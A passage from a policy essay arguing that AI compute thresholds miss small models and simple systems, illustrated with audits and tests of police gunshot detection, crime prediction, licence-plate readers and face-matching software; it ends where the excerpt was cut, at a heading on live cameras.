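Some models that do harm are too small for any existing compute threshold to catch. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, examined models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, many of which can run on a good home computer.

Puri averaged six benchmark scores for each of more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard. He then tracked how large a model had to be to beat a given average, using the 25th percentile of size among the models that did so. The size needed to score 35%, on a leaderboard where the best model scored 52%, fell about tenfold in a year. He acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, in which case the scores overstate what the models can do in practice.

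Next, Puri estimated how much computing power an attacker would need. He started from real cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, and broke each into the text, images and audio an attacker would have to generate. One case was a disinformation campaign of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts around the Brexit vote. He measured the work for each kind of content on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre chip, and ran simulations that varied details such as image resolution and post length. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware. Ten V100s, which together cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, would supply more computing power than even his upper estimates called for.

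Tighter limits on computing would restrict people doing ordinary work before they restricted attackers. Puri took the same measurements for five ordinary jobs, including transcribing customer calls and predicting protein structures, and each needed more computing than any of the attacks. An attacker could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content with the computing used for one academic biology experiment.

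That comparison concerns the compute needed for particular jobs on particular chips, so it bears more directly on export controls than on a threshold for training frontier models. But Puri is right that his small models also fall below the EU's training threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word. A model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need

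6 × 30 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 ≈ 2.7 × 10^24 operations,

or about a quarter of the EU's figure.

Puri acknowledges that he does not prove models this small could carry out the campaigns successfully. He relies on other experiments for that, including one in which people identified machine-made faces only about 60% of the time. His study is good evidence that criminals need little computing power, but weaker evidence of how much harm they would do.

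Most of his examples are small but capable models, not simple systems. One that comes close is DeepNude, an app that used a lightweight image model to turn ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes. That was the only harmful thing it could do, and it would have shown no ability in biological or cyber tests. Narrow tools can also be deadly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for the most toxic molecules. In under six hours, it generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known agents and new compounds that might be even deadlier.

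The setting can matter as much as the software. If a face matcher fails to unlock a phone, the owner types in a code, but if the police use the same software to identify a suspect, an error can put the wrong person in jail.

### Misplaced thresholds and harm without capability

Lawmakers can correct a threshold that is set at the wrong level. If models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turn out to help people make weapons, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would cover them. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold without a new act of parliament. Hooker's evidence about efficient models, Anthropic's disclosure and much of Puri's study concern this kind of failure.

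Moving the threshold does not help when the harm does not depend on capability. The threshold would have to be zero, and so cover every system, to include a mine's pressure plate or a points formula for ranking suspects.

Training a face matcher takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, by the rough estimate given earlier. A threshold of 10^19 would cover it if the law also dropped the requirement that a model be general-purpose. But according to Heim and Koessler, one A100, a data-centre chip, can perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a model trained on one chip would pass the threshold in about nine hours. Students and small firms would have to report routine work, and regulators would have a list too long to be useful.

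For some harms, a capability threshold could put the strictest duties on the wrong product. A better face matcher makes fewer mistakes, so the least capable one on the market may most need restricting. Heim and Koessler describe a similar tension in general-purpose models. People rely more heavily on a capable model, so its failures do more harm, but it may fail less often. They think the data are too poor to tell which effect is larger.

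### How a crude system can do more harm

A simple formula shows why capability and harm can come apart. The expected harm from wrongful actions in a year is

E = n × p × s

where n is the number of people exposed to a system, p the chance that an exposed person suffers a wrongful action, and s the severity of that action. This resembles the formula for misuse given earlier, but it counts people exposed instead of attempted attacks.

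The figures below are invented. They compare a crude face matcher that police use on crowds with a capable model that investigators use in a few serious cases.

| | Crude matcher | Capable model |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed in a year | 2,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of wrongful detention | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Days in custody for each wrongful detention | 2 | 30 |
| Expected harm | 2,000 days | 300 days |

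On average, exposure to the capable model harms a person 300 times as much as exposure to the crude matcher does. But the crude matcher does almost seven times as much total harm because the police use it on many more people.

Better software might not reduce the total. A matcher with half the error rate would cut the harm to 1,000 days if the police checked the same number of faces. If its reputation for accuracy led them to check four times as many, the harm would rise to 4,000 days. Rules about when police may run a search could therefore matter more than improvements to the software.

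The formula is only a rough guide. It treats a thousand people who each lose two days as equal to one person who loses 2,000 days, although most people would think the second case far worse. It also leaves out people who avoid a lawful protest because they fear a false match. Anyone applying it to a real system would need measured error rates, and would have to decide how to compare a search, an arrest and a death.

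### Extreme and irreversible outcomes

A defender of thresholds can accept this arithmetic and still object that the table leaves out the main reason for having them. Biological attacks are rare, but developers test whether frontier models could help someone carry one out because a single attack could kill millions of people, and nobody could reverse it.

Suppose that the capable model also has a chance q each year of contributing to a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. If each victim loses 40 years of life, or 14,600 days, the catastrophe costs 1.46 × 10^11 days. The capable model becomes the more harmful of the two when q exceeds

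(2,000 − 300) / (1.46 × 10^11) ≈ 1.2 × 10^-8,

or about one in 86 million. If q is one in a million, the catastrophe adds 146,000 days of expected harm, 73 times the matcher's total.

This is a strong reply, even though nobody can measure such a small probability for an event that has never happened. Estimates of q might differ by a factor of a thousand, which is enough to reverse the result. Counting a day in custody as equal to a lost day of life probably understates the harm from a catastrophe. A government that cares about expected harm therefore has good reason to test the most capable models, even if most of the tests find nothing.

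Irreversibility also affects when a government should act. A police force can stop using a bad matcher, and a court can release and compensate people jailed because of its errors. Regulators can learn from these mistakes and prevent later ones, but they may not have that chance after an engineered pandemic. It makes sense to test before release for harms that might happen once on a vast scale, and to rely more on monitoring and penalties for harms that happen often.

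That division works only if somebody does the monitoring and imposes the penalties. It is also less reassuring for weapons, because an army cannot restore a leg lost to a mine. And the argument from extreme outcomes is no reason to leave simple systems unregulated, because a government can both test frontier models and restrict police searches.

Regulating advanced models and regulating simple systems may compete for staff and attention. Hooker warns that governments have few technical specialists and that compute thresholds direct them towards future models while existing models already do harm. She wants governments to say openly which risks they are prioritising. But auditing arrests takes different skills from testing a model for help with biological weapons, so the competition is probably limited.

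### Domain-specific and moving thresholds

One proposed fix is to set a lower threshold for models in a dangerous field. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did this, setting a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for those trained primarily on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that one model had reached the lower threshold by July 2024. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

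The order showed that a rule could treat a narrow model as dangerous at a thousandth of the usual compute. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this approach suited biology. Specialised biological tools depend heavily on data quality and generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a workable threshold might cover a great many laboratories. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that regulators may struggle to verify how much of a model's training data is biological.

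A legislature could copy the approach and set a threshold of 10^18 operations for models trained mainly on faces, which would cover the matcher in the earlier estimate. But nearly any useful face matcher would exceed that threshold, so the law's coverage would depend almost entirely on which models counted as "trained mainly on faces". The legislature might as well regulate face matching directly.

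Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically as models change. Regulators would rank models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5–10%. The EU defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60% of the median. Hooker also suggests comparing specialised models with one another instead of with general-purpose ones.

A percentile threshold would ensure that regulators always examine some models already in use. However, models above it may be safe, and models below it may be dangerous. It would cover simple systems only if regulators included them in the ranking and measured something other than capability.

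The number of people affected would be a useful measure. The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, however simple their software is. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with user numbers to cover the most widely used models, though nobody knows those numbers before release. For coercive systems, a regulator would have to count the people exposed to the system instead of its users. A gunshot detector may have only a few dozen users in a police control room, but the officers who respond to its alerts stop people across a whole city.

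### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold can cover a simple system without being adapted. Koessler and colleagues give an example from the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The invented matcher wrongly detains one in 2,000 exposed people each year. If lawmakers applied the same limits to wrongful detention, the matcher's risk would be 500 times the stricter limit and five times the looser one, so it would fail both.

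Unreliable estimates are the main obstacle to using risk thresholds for frontier models, but they are less of a problem for many simple systems. A police force that makes thousands of stops has records to check, and hospitals can count mine injuries. Regulators could therefore use risk thresholds for simple systems before they can rely on them for advanced ones, provided somebody independent collects the figures. Koessler and colleagues warn that such limits give companies an incentive to produce low estimates, and a police force would have the same incentive to count only the mistakes it admits.

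A fixed limit requires officials to decide, before they see the results, how much harm they will accept. But it can also be treated as permission to cause harm up to that level. Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds draw mainly on the principle of utility, which concerns general welfare more than individual liberty. If police stayed below an annual limit on wrongful detentions, that would not make a detention acceptable to the person wrongly held. Regulators can reduce this problem by setting stricter limits for vulnerable people, as US rules for oil and gas facilities do around schools, hospitals and prisons. They can also ban some practices whatever the estimated risk.

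### Regulating companies instead of models

Another fix is to regulate the developer as a whole. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach, known as entity-based regulation, in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. For instance, a law could require any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research to manage risks across all its work. The company would still be covered even if it found a way to train its next model with a tenth of the compute.

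Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the case for entity-based rules, since a rich and capable developer can now advance the frontier with models below 10^26 operations. Such rules could also address risks inside a company before it releases anything. The financial tests in California's law and Anthropic's June proposal partly adopt this approach, but both still cover only developers with a model above a compute threshold.

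If capability thresholds miss simple systems, a test of AI spending would make this problem worse, because the maker of a gunshot detector may spend little on AI research and a mine manufacturer may spend nothing. Legislators could instead place duties on the police force or army that uses the system, regardless of its cost or maker. Those duties would depend on whom the organisation stops, detains or injures, and would need no capability threshold.

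## Audits of police technology in use

In some cities, inspectors general, comptrollers and city auditors have compiled independent figures on police technology from police records. These figures cover what officers do after an alert, which a technical test leaves out. An engineer can play recordings of gunshots and fireworks to a microphone and count its mistakes, but people come to harm later, when officers decide whom to stop and whether to search them.

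Auditors connect alerts to police stops by matching records. Each alert has a number in the dispatch log, and if an officer writes the same number on a stop report, an auditor can link the two. This method misses stops that officers did not record or filed under the wrong number.

### From a loud noise to a police stop

ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, operated in more than 100 US cities by 2021. Its maker is now called SoundThinking. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) sets out the usual steps from a noise to a police response:

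1. Microphones around a neighbourhood pick up a sudden loud noise, and software flags it as a possible gunshot.
2. The software works out where the noise came from. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so if a bang reaches one sensor half a second before another, the source is about 170 metres closer to the first. Readings from more sensors, and the angle at which the sound arrives, narrow the location down.
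3. A reviewer at the company listens to the recording and decides whether it was gunfire.
4. If the reviewer thinks it was, the company alerts the police. In Chicago, a police analyst then contacted the emergency dispatch centre, which sent officers.
5. The officers look for victims, shell casings and suspects, and report the outcome as a code.

The reviewers can reject a large share of the sounds. In Houston, they classed only 5,450 of 15,449 as gunfire between December 2020 and February 2023, according to the Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor's *Overview of Municipal Evaluations on Gunshot Detection Systems* (2024). But fireworks can sound a lot like gunfire, and the company designed the review to take less than a minute. Chicago police gave the alerts the same priority as a gun crime in progress, so officers arrived expecting somebody armed and knowing little else about the situation.

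### Chicago's 50,176 alerts

The Chicago Office of Inspector General analysed all 50,176 alerts to which the city's police responded between 1 January 2020 and 31 May 2021. Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, and 4,556 of those outcomes were crimes that probably involved a gun, such as reckless firing, battery with a handgun or murder.

Those 4,556 cases are 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of alerts with a recorded outcome. The two percentages are easy to confuse because the audit's summary describes the 4,556 as part of the 41,830 outcomes but then gives 9.1%, in a sentence that SoundThinking and the Minneapolis auditors both later quoted. The lower percentage is calculated as if the 8,346 alerts without a recorded outcome had produced no evidence. The higher one leaves them out, which is reasonable if they turned out much like the rest. Even if officers had found evidence of a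 gun crime at all 8,346, the share of all alerts with such evidence would have been 25.7%.

The auditors' choice of crimes made little difference. They counted every murder, although about a tenth of the city's murders in 2020 were not shootings. They left out 766 cases of damage to vehicles or property, though bullets may have caused some of the damage.

The auditors could link only 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%, to a recorded stop. Officers stopped 1,740 people after those alerts, and as many as seven after a single one. Officers patted somebody down after 825 of the alerts and recovered a gun after 152. In one case, officers answering an alert for a single shot stopped a man who walked out from the side of a building. They patted him down because of bulges in his pockets, found a can of alcohol and a pipe, and arrested him for possessing crack cocaine.

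The records behind the 2.1% figure are incomplete, so it does not establish that officers usually looked around and left. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but did not carry the number of any alert. The auditors read a sample of 72. In 13, the officer had named the right alert in the written account but filed the stop under a different number. In ten, the officer was not responding to a particular alert and instead cited the area's history of alerts.

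That history can help make a stop lawful. Police in the United States may briefly detain someone if they have reasonable suspicion of a crime. The Supreme Court has held that being in a high-crime area is not enough by itself, but that officers may consider it along with other signs. Some Chicago officers used frequent ShotSpotter alerts in this way. One patted down a man in a badly parked car after seeing him adjust his waistband and lean forward in an area "known for its high volume" of alerts. Others stopped a pedestrian who had given them the middle finger, and thought a heavy object in his pocket might be a gun, partly because of the many alerts nearby. Neither man had a weapon. The auditors found an arrest in only one of the ten cases.

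If the sample was typical, about 190 of the 1,366 stops relied partly on an area's alert history. This estimate is very rough because it comes from ten cases, and it leaves out officers who reasoned the same way without writing it down. Still, the reports show how a false alert can affect someone who was nowhere near it. Unconfirmed alerts count toward an area's total, so an alert set off by a firework in March can help an officer justify a search there in May.

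The audit gives a minimum number of people stopped, but not how likely a stop was to be wrongful, because the auditors did not judge whether each one was lawful. They made no recommendations. Eight months before they published, Chicago had extended its contract for the system, which was worth $33 million over the first three years. In February 2024, after several more years of argument, the city announced that it would not renew the contract and would stop using the system that September.

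### How the maker can claim 97% accuracy

SoundThinking disputes critics' interpretation of these figures. Its *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that officers can fail to find evidence of a real shooting, for example because the shooter picked up the casings or the witnesses left. The company puts its accuracy above 97% and its false-positive rate at 0.5% across all customers over four years, citing the firm Edgeworth Analytics.

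The company's figures differ from the auditors' because the two treat unexplained alerts differently. Edgeworth counted an alert as correct unless a police customer reported an error. The auditors counted alerts that led to evidence of a gun crime. Suppose a city receives 1,000 alerts, and officers find evidence of gunfire at 100, report five as fireworks and find nothing at the other 895. The company can claim a false-positive rate of 0.5%, while an auditor can report that only 10% of alerts produced evidence. The real share of false alerts could be anywhere from 0.5% to 90%.

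So 9.1% is not an accuracy rate. In the inspector general's press release, *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence*, deputy inspector general Deborah Witzburg explains that the study "is not about technological accuracy, it's about operational value". But SoundThinking's point about missing evidence also weakens its own 97% figure, because an officer who finds an empty street usually cannot tell whether the alert was false, and so has no error to report. The company also argues that police would stop relying on a system that kept sending them to calls where they found nothing. In Chicago, though, department orders required an immediate dispatch, whatever individual officers thought of the technology.

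SoundThinking's best argument is that its system detects shootings that nobody reports. By the company's own analysis, the system alerted Chicago police to over 800 more gunshot victims during the audit period than 911 callers did. If that is right, the system had a benefit that the 9.1% figure does not measure. The auditors also did not check how often 911 calls about gunfire led to evidence, so the audit does not show whether a ShotSpotter alert was a worse reason to send officers than a phone call.

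### New York's contract

Auditors in New York had better records than those in Chicago and found similar rates. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, sampled eight months. Police confirmed 20% of alerts as shootings in July 2022, 17% in September 2022, and between 8% and 13% in each of the first six months of 2023. An alert counted as confirmed if police found physical evidence, video, a victim or a witness, made an arrest at the scene, or received a 911 call reporting the shooting. This test is broader than Chicago's, so bad record-keeping probably doesn't fully explain Chicago's low figure.

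New York police also separated alerts they judged false from those they could not settle. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, they confirmed 122 as shootings, classed 47 as unfounded and left 771 unconfirmed. If officers classified the confirmed and unfounded alerts correctly, between 5% and 87% of all the alerts were false. The minimum is ten times the false-alert rate that SoundThinking gives across all its customers, though one month in one city may not be typical.

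The contract took no account of false positives. It measured performance as

alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

and set a target of 90%. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, for a score of 105/135, or 78%. If it had also sent 165 alerts for fireworks, its score would have risen to 270/300, exactly the target. The auditors did not accuse the company of padding its figures. But under this formula a missed shooting could cost the company money, and an unnecessary police visit could not.

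A police department might reasonably accept many false alerts to reach more victims. No one called 911 about 33 of the 122 shootings confirmed in June 2023. But the other alerts also burden residents whom officers question or search, and residents do not negotiate the contract.

The police objected that later investigations may confirm more shootings than officers can confirm at the scene. The auditors answered that the department did not keep the data needed to check this. They recommended that the department not renew the contract without a fuller evaluation. The department refused, arguing that losing the system could endanger officers and the public.

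The New York City Comptroller calculated that police officers spent about 427 hours on unconfirmed alerts in June 2023, assuming one officer answered each alert. The findings are good evidence of possible waste and a badly designed contract. They provide little evidence about coercion because the auditors did not count how many people those officers stopped.

### Predicting where crime will happen

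Place-based prediction software ranks locations instead of people. PredPol, a well-known product whose maker later renamed itself Geolitica, used the type, place and time of crimes reported to police. It divided a city into squares of 500 by 500 feet, estimated the risk of crime in each, and marked the riskiest on a map for each shift. Officers were supposed to patrol those squares when they had no calls to answer.

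In the version that its developers published in 2015, the expected rate of crime in a square at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the square's usual rate and the sum runs over past crimes there, each at a time tᵢ. Every crime temporarily raises the expected rate. θ sets the size of the rise and ω how quickly it fades. Suppose that μ is 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary yesterday adds about 0.018, so the rate almost triples to 0.028. After a month, the same burglary adds only 0.001. But even at the higher rate, the square will see no crime on about 97 days in 100.

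In 2023, Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tested 23,631 Geolitica crime predictions made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported to the police. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1% for burglaries.

The software could have had these success rates and still done better than chance. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 670 of the squares. If it had 600 relevant crimes a year, spread evenly, a square picked at random would have about a 0.25% chance of one on any given day. Software that was right 0.5% of the time would be twice as good as a random choice and still wrong 199 times out of 200. It might help a commander plan patrols, but it would give an officer almost no reason to suspect someone for being in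 a predicted square.

A Plainfield police captain told the journalists that he did not believe his department had used the predictions often, if at all. Bad predictions do little direct harm if officers ignore them, and comparing predictions with crime reports cannot show whether officers ignored them.

The inspector general who oversees the Los Angeles police reviewed the department's data-driven programmes in 2019 and tried to find out how officers used PredPol. Records of the time officers spent in the squares marked by the software were too unreliable to show whether it had reduced crime. The review also found that police had used inconsistent criteria to put people on a separate list of "chronic offenders". The department stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing cost.

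Neither investigation established how many people officers stopped because of a prediction. An officer can copy the number of a gunshot alert onto a form, but the report of a stop may not show that the officer was patrolling a marked square.

### Licence-plate readers

Many recent audits concern automated licence-plate readers. A roadside or car-mounted camera photographs each passing plate, and software converts the image to text and compares it with a "hot list" of vehicles that police are looking for. A match can send an alert straight to officers. Police can also search the stored records to see where a car has been.

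The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Los Angeles Police Department Automatic License Plate Reader System* (2026) covered August and September 2025. The cameras read plates more than 210 million times in those two months, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. Officers acknowledged 161 alerts as accurate matches, then found that the cars were not stolen. In many cases, police had already recovered the car or learned that nobody had stolen it, but the plate was still on the alert list, so the driver could well be the owner.

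Such a mistake can be dangerous because Los Angeles officers often respond to a match with a "high-risk" stop, in which they call for backup and air support and order the driver out of the car. Department policy required officers to try to verify the alert first, but they often did not. 404 Media describes all 161 cases as people pulled over, but the passage it quotes from the review counts alerts that officers investigated, so the number of stops may be lower.

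As in Chicago, the error rate depends on the denominator. The 161 mistaken alerts amount to one in every 1.3 million plate readings. Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* gives an error rate of 32.3%, which is 161 divided by the sum of 161 and the 337 stolen cars that police recovered. That rate is closer to what a driver facing armed officers would want to know, but it is only a rough guide because police took no action on 4,575 of the 5,911 plates that the system flagged, and nobody knows how many of those entries were out of date.

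The department blamed other police forces and owners for delays in clearing plates from the list. It let its contract with Flock Safety, the largest US supplier of plate readers, expire, and put off any new contracts until after a full audit. The readers had also contributed to 74 arrests, as well as the recovered cars.

An audit in Austin, Texas, was much more favourable. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025) covered the first three quarters of a trial that began in March 2024. The system produced 13,122 matches with national lists, and police made 165 arrests. The auditors read all 286 forms on which officers had explained a stop or attempted stop, and found none incorrect or unjustified.

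Austin may have managed its plate readers better, but its auditors also used a different test, which was whether the officer's stated reason met the city's rules. A stop of a car wrongly listed as stolen could pass that test. The auditors also depended on officers to fill in the forms. The number of plates scanned was partly an estimate, because Flock deleted the data after seven days and the police had failed to save some of it in time.

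### Searches of stored plate records

Most of the stored records are of people police are not looking for. KERO reported that state auditors, in an earlier audit of the Los Angeles police, found more than 320 million plate images, of which about 400,000 had matched a list. Anyone with access to such a collection can use it to follow a particular person. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that, by August 2026, The Washington Post had found more than 50 cases of officers searching plate databases without authorisation, often to spy on wives, girlfriends and former partners.

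Several police forces have since checked their search logs. An audit in Atlanta flagged about 79 of 115,578 searches (0.07%) for further review, as Abusaid (2026) reports in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*. By November, the department had tightened its policy and begun monthly audits, according to 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026). An audit in Pasadena, California, found no misuse, according to Pasadena Now's *Audit Finds No Misuse of Pasadena Police Flock License Plate Reader System* (2026).

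A log with no suspicious entries is only modest reassurance, because an officer who is stalking somebody can enter a plausible reason for the search. The San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury's *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026) examined California agencies' 2025 searches of one local force's data. In 13.1% of them, the only reason given was "Investigation". The logs also record which agency ran a search but not who received the result, so an officer could look up a plate for an outside agency without the log showing that agency's involvement.

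The grand jury asked 17 police operators in the county for their own audits. It rated seven of the audits strong, four partial and two weak, and the other four operators produced none. An audit can also test compliance with data rules without examining stops, so a force could comply fully and still stop the wrong drivers. LOGIS's *Automated License Plate Reader Biennial Audit* (2025), for example, found that police in St. Paul, Minnesota, complied with a state law on how they store, share and control access to plate data.

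San Francisco's police found 299 improper searches of their license-plate data over about a year (Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, *Feds ‘improperly’ accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds*, 2026). Federal and out-of-state agencies had gained access despite a California law against sharing plate data outside the state. Police said the improper searches made up 0.005% of the total and that none concerned immigration enforcement (Piedmont Exedra, *Flock Safety denies that feds directly accessed San Francisco's camera system*, 2026). But the police chief acknowledged his department did not know which searches had found a car or what information the agencies had passed on (KALW, *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'*, 2026).

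A small percentage of improper searches can still include very serious harm. Lartey describes a San Jose officer who looked up a woman after she accused his cousin of domestic violence, and then told the cousin where she had been. An audit would count the officer's lookup as one improper search, even though the information could have got her killed.

### Whether better technology would have prevented the harm

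More capable technology would have prevented some of these harms. In February 2026, a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread a plate, and police held an innocent couple at gunpoint while their baby sat in the car. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns on civil liberties, describes the case in *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026). Police would not have pursued the couple if the camera had read the plate correctly. Similarly, with a better gunshot detector, police would send fewer officers to investigate fireworks.

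In Los Angeles, a perfect camera would have produced the same 161 alerts, because the plates were on the list. The remedy was to remove the plates promptly and make officers check before a stop. A more advanced system might compare the list with recovery reports automatically, but an ordinary database could do the same if police forces kept the list and the reports up to date.

A perfect detector would have solved only part of Chicago's problem. It would have removed the false alerts from an area's history, but officers could still have cited the genuine ones, perhaps with more confidence. Officers still could not have used it to tell whether the man in the parked car had a gun.

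Detroit's 2022 policy changes let officers consider a ShotSpotter alert but forbid them to make it the sole basis for a stop, according to the Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor. Officers must have grounds to suspect the particular person, and they may not use the technology as a pretext for stopping people merely because they are in the area. Because the rule governs how officers use alerts, it would apply however accurate the detector was, but it protects residents only if officers follow it.

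Greater capability could make deliberate misuse worse. An officer looking for a former partner would find her sooner with a system that read more license plates, made fewer mistakes and searched more cities at once.

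## Controlled tests and field trials of police technology

Laboratory tests can measure the error rates that police records leave uncertain, and field trials can show whether a system reduces crime or injuries. Researchers now have detailed laboratory results for face matching. Field trials are scarcer, and few have counted the people police stopped or searched.

### How face matching works

A face-matching program uses a neural network to turn a photograph into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It compares that template with the templates in a database and gives each pair a similarity score. The operator chooses a match setting, the lowest score that counts as a match. A higher setting produces fewer false positives but misses more people who are in the database.

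The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-matching programs from around the world. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that each developer uses its own scoring scale, which may run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. The score is not a probability, so 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that two photographs show the same person.

Detectives often search without setting a minimum match score. They ask for a fixed number of the most similar faces, and the program returns that many even if the person they want is not in the database. In that case every face on the list is wrong, and the detective has to rule them all out. A more accurate program would not help, because it would still return a full list.

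When police do use a match setting, the size of the database matters. If the program wrongly matches two different people with probability f, the chance that a search of N people produces at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ N × f

as long as N × f is small. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, applies this to a casino with a list of 500 known cheats. If f is one in a million, an innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so 10,000 visitors would produce about five false matches a day. Some programs do not follow the formula and keep their false positive rate roughly constant as the list grows, which is one reason to test each product separately.

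The best face recognition programs have become very good at finding people who are in the database. Grother, who works at NIST, put his own 2004 portrait in a database with those of 12 million other people, then had ten programs search for it using later photographs. They found him, including from a 2014 photograph in which he had turned his head 90 degrees. He expects a leading program to succeed every time if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old and the new one is reasonably clear. The remaining problem for police is mostly with searches for people who are not in the database.

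### NIST's results by demographic group

A 2019 NIST study found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. NIST's current tests show that some developers, but not all, have greatly narrowed the gap.

For these tests, NIST built a database of about 728,000 border-crossing photographs of 350,000 adults born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa or Eastern Europe. It then searched the database with 858,000 good-quality photographs from visa-style applications, some showing people in the database and some showing people who were not. For each program, NIST chose the match setting that gave a false positive in 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the database, and used the same setting for everyone else.

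With one program, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women, so roughly 40% of searches for absent East Asian women returned somebody else. For West African women, it was about 19 times the Eastern European rate. With another program, no group's rate was more than three times that of the Eastern European women.

Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database, which held about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women. False matches happen mostly within a group, so the East Asian women had about 3.4 times as many chances of a false match. Dividing by 3.4 still leaves a roughly 60-fold gap in the program's ability to tell two women apart.

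A group can suffer most of the errors even if it is a minority in the database. In an example from NIST, a database contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the program confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. If police search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the database, the expected result is 200 false positives among the women and eight among the men.

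Error rates also vary with age. Grother reports that a 2023 program from the company Innovatrics wrongly matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, compared with one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

NIST attributes these gaps to developers who did not train their programs on diverse faces or try to equalise the error rates. Grother found that some Chinese programs have low false positive rates on Chinese faces, which fits that explanation. A buyer can choose a program with small gaps, or raise the score required for a match until the false positive rate is acceptable even for the group with the highest rate, though the program will then miss some correct matches.

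Critics of these tests, including Canmetin and colleagues, object that the photographs are much better than the blurred stills police often have. NIST replies that the gaps appear even without poor photographs. Its *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positives come mainly from real resemblance between faces and occur even in pristine images. This is good evidence that the gaps exist, but a weaker guide to how many errors to expect in police work. Grother himself shows that very low-resolution images of two different people can receive high similarity scores, and NIST accepts that nobody has fully measured how poor image quality affects false positives.

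### The UK police database

British police use facial recognition software to search about 19 million custody photographs roughly 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, ran the test and reported it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 images. The volunteer's photograph was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914.

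With no match setting, the software put the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. At a setting of 0.9, it found 91.9% of them and produced no false positives at all. At 0.8, large differences appeared:

| Person searched for, not in the database | Searches with a false positive at 0.8 |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

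A false match puts the wrongly identified person at risk. If police search with a photograph of an unknown woman who robbed a shop and the software returns another woman's custody photograph, officers may visit the second woman.

The choice between settings of 0.8 and 0.9 affected who faced that risk more than the software's ability to recognise faces, which was nearly perfect. The Home Office puts the hit rate at the setting police used at over 99%, well above the 91.9% measured at 0.9, so police were evidently using a lower setting. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to keep a system they knew to be biased, because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

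The forces had a reason to want longer lists. At 0.9, the software would miss about eight in every 100 people it could have found, and some of those may be dangerous. The Home Office also stresses that a search result is only intelligence, which a trained operator and then an investigating officer must check. But the National Physical Laboratory tested only the software, so its figures do not show how many false matches the checkers catch. Checkers in the United States do not catch them all, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests there.

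Newer technology would probably have helped. The police were using software from 2020, which its maker had since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. In its *Summary* (2025), the Home Office reports that the replacement can search accurately at settings with no significant differences between groups, though police will still have to use those settings. The department has also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces have used the old system.

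### Live cameras

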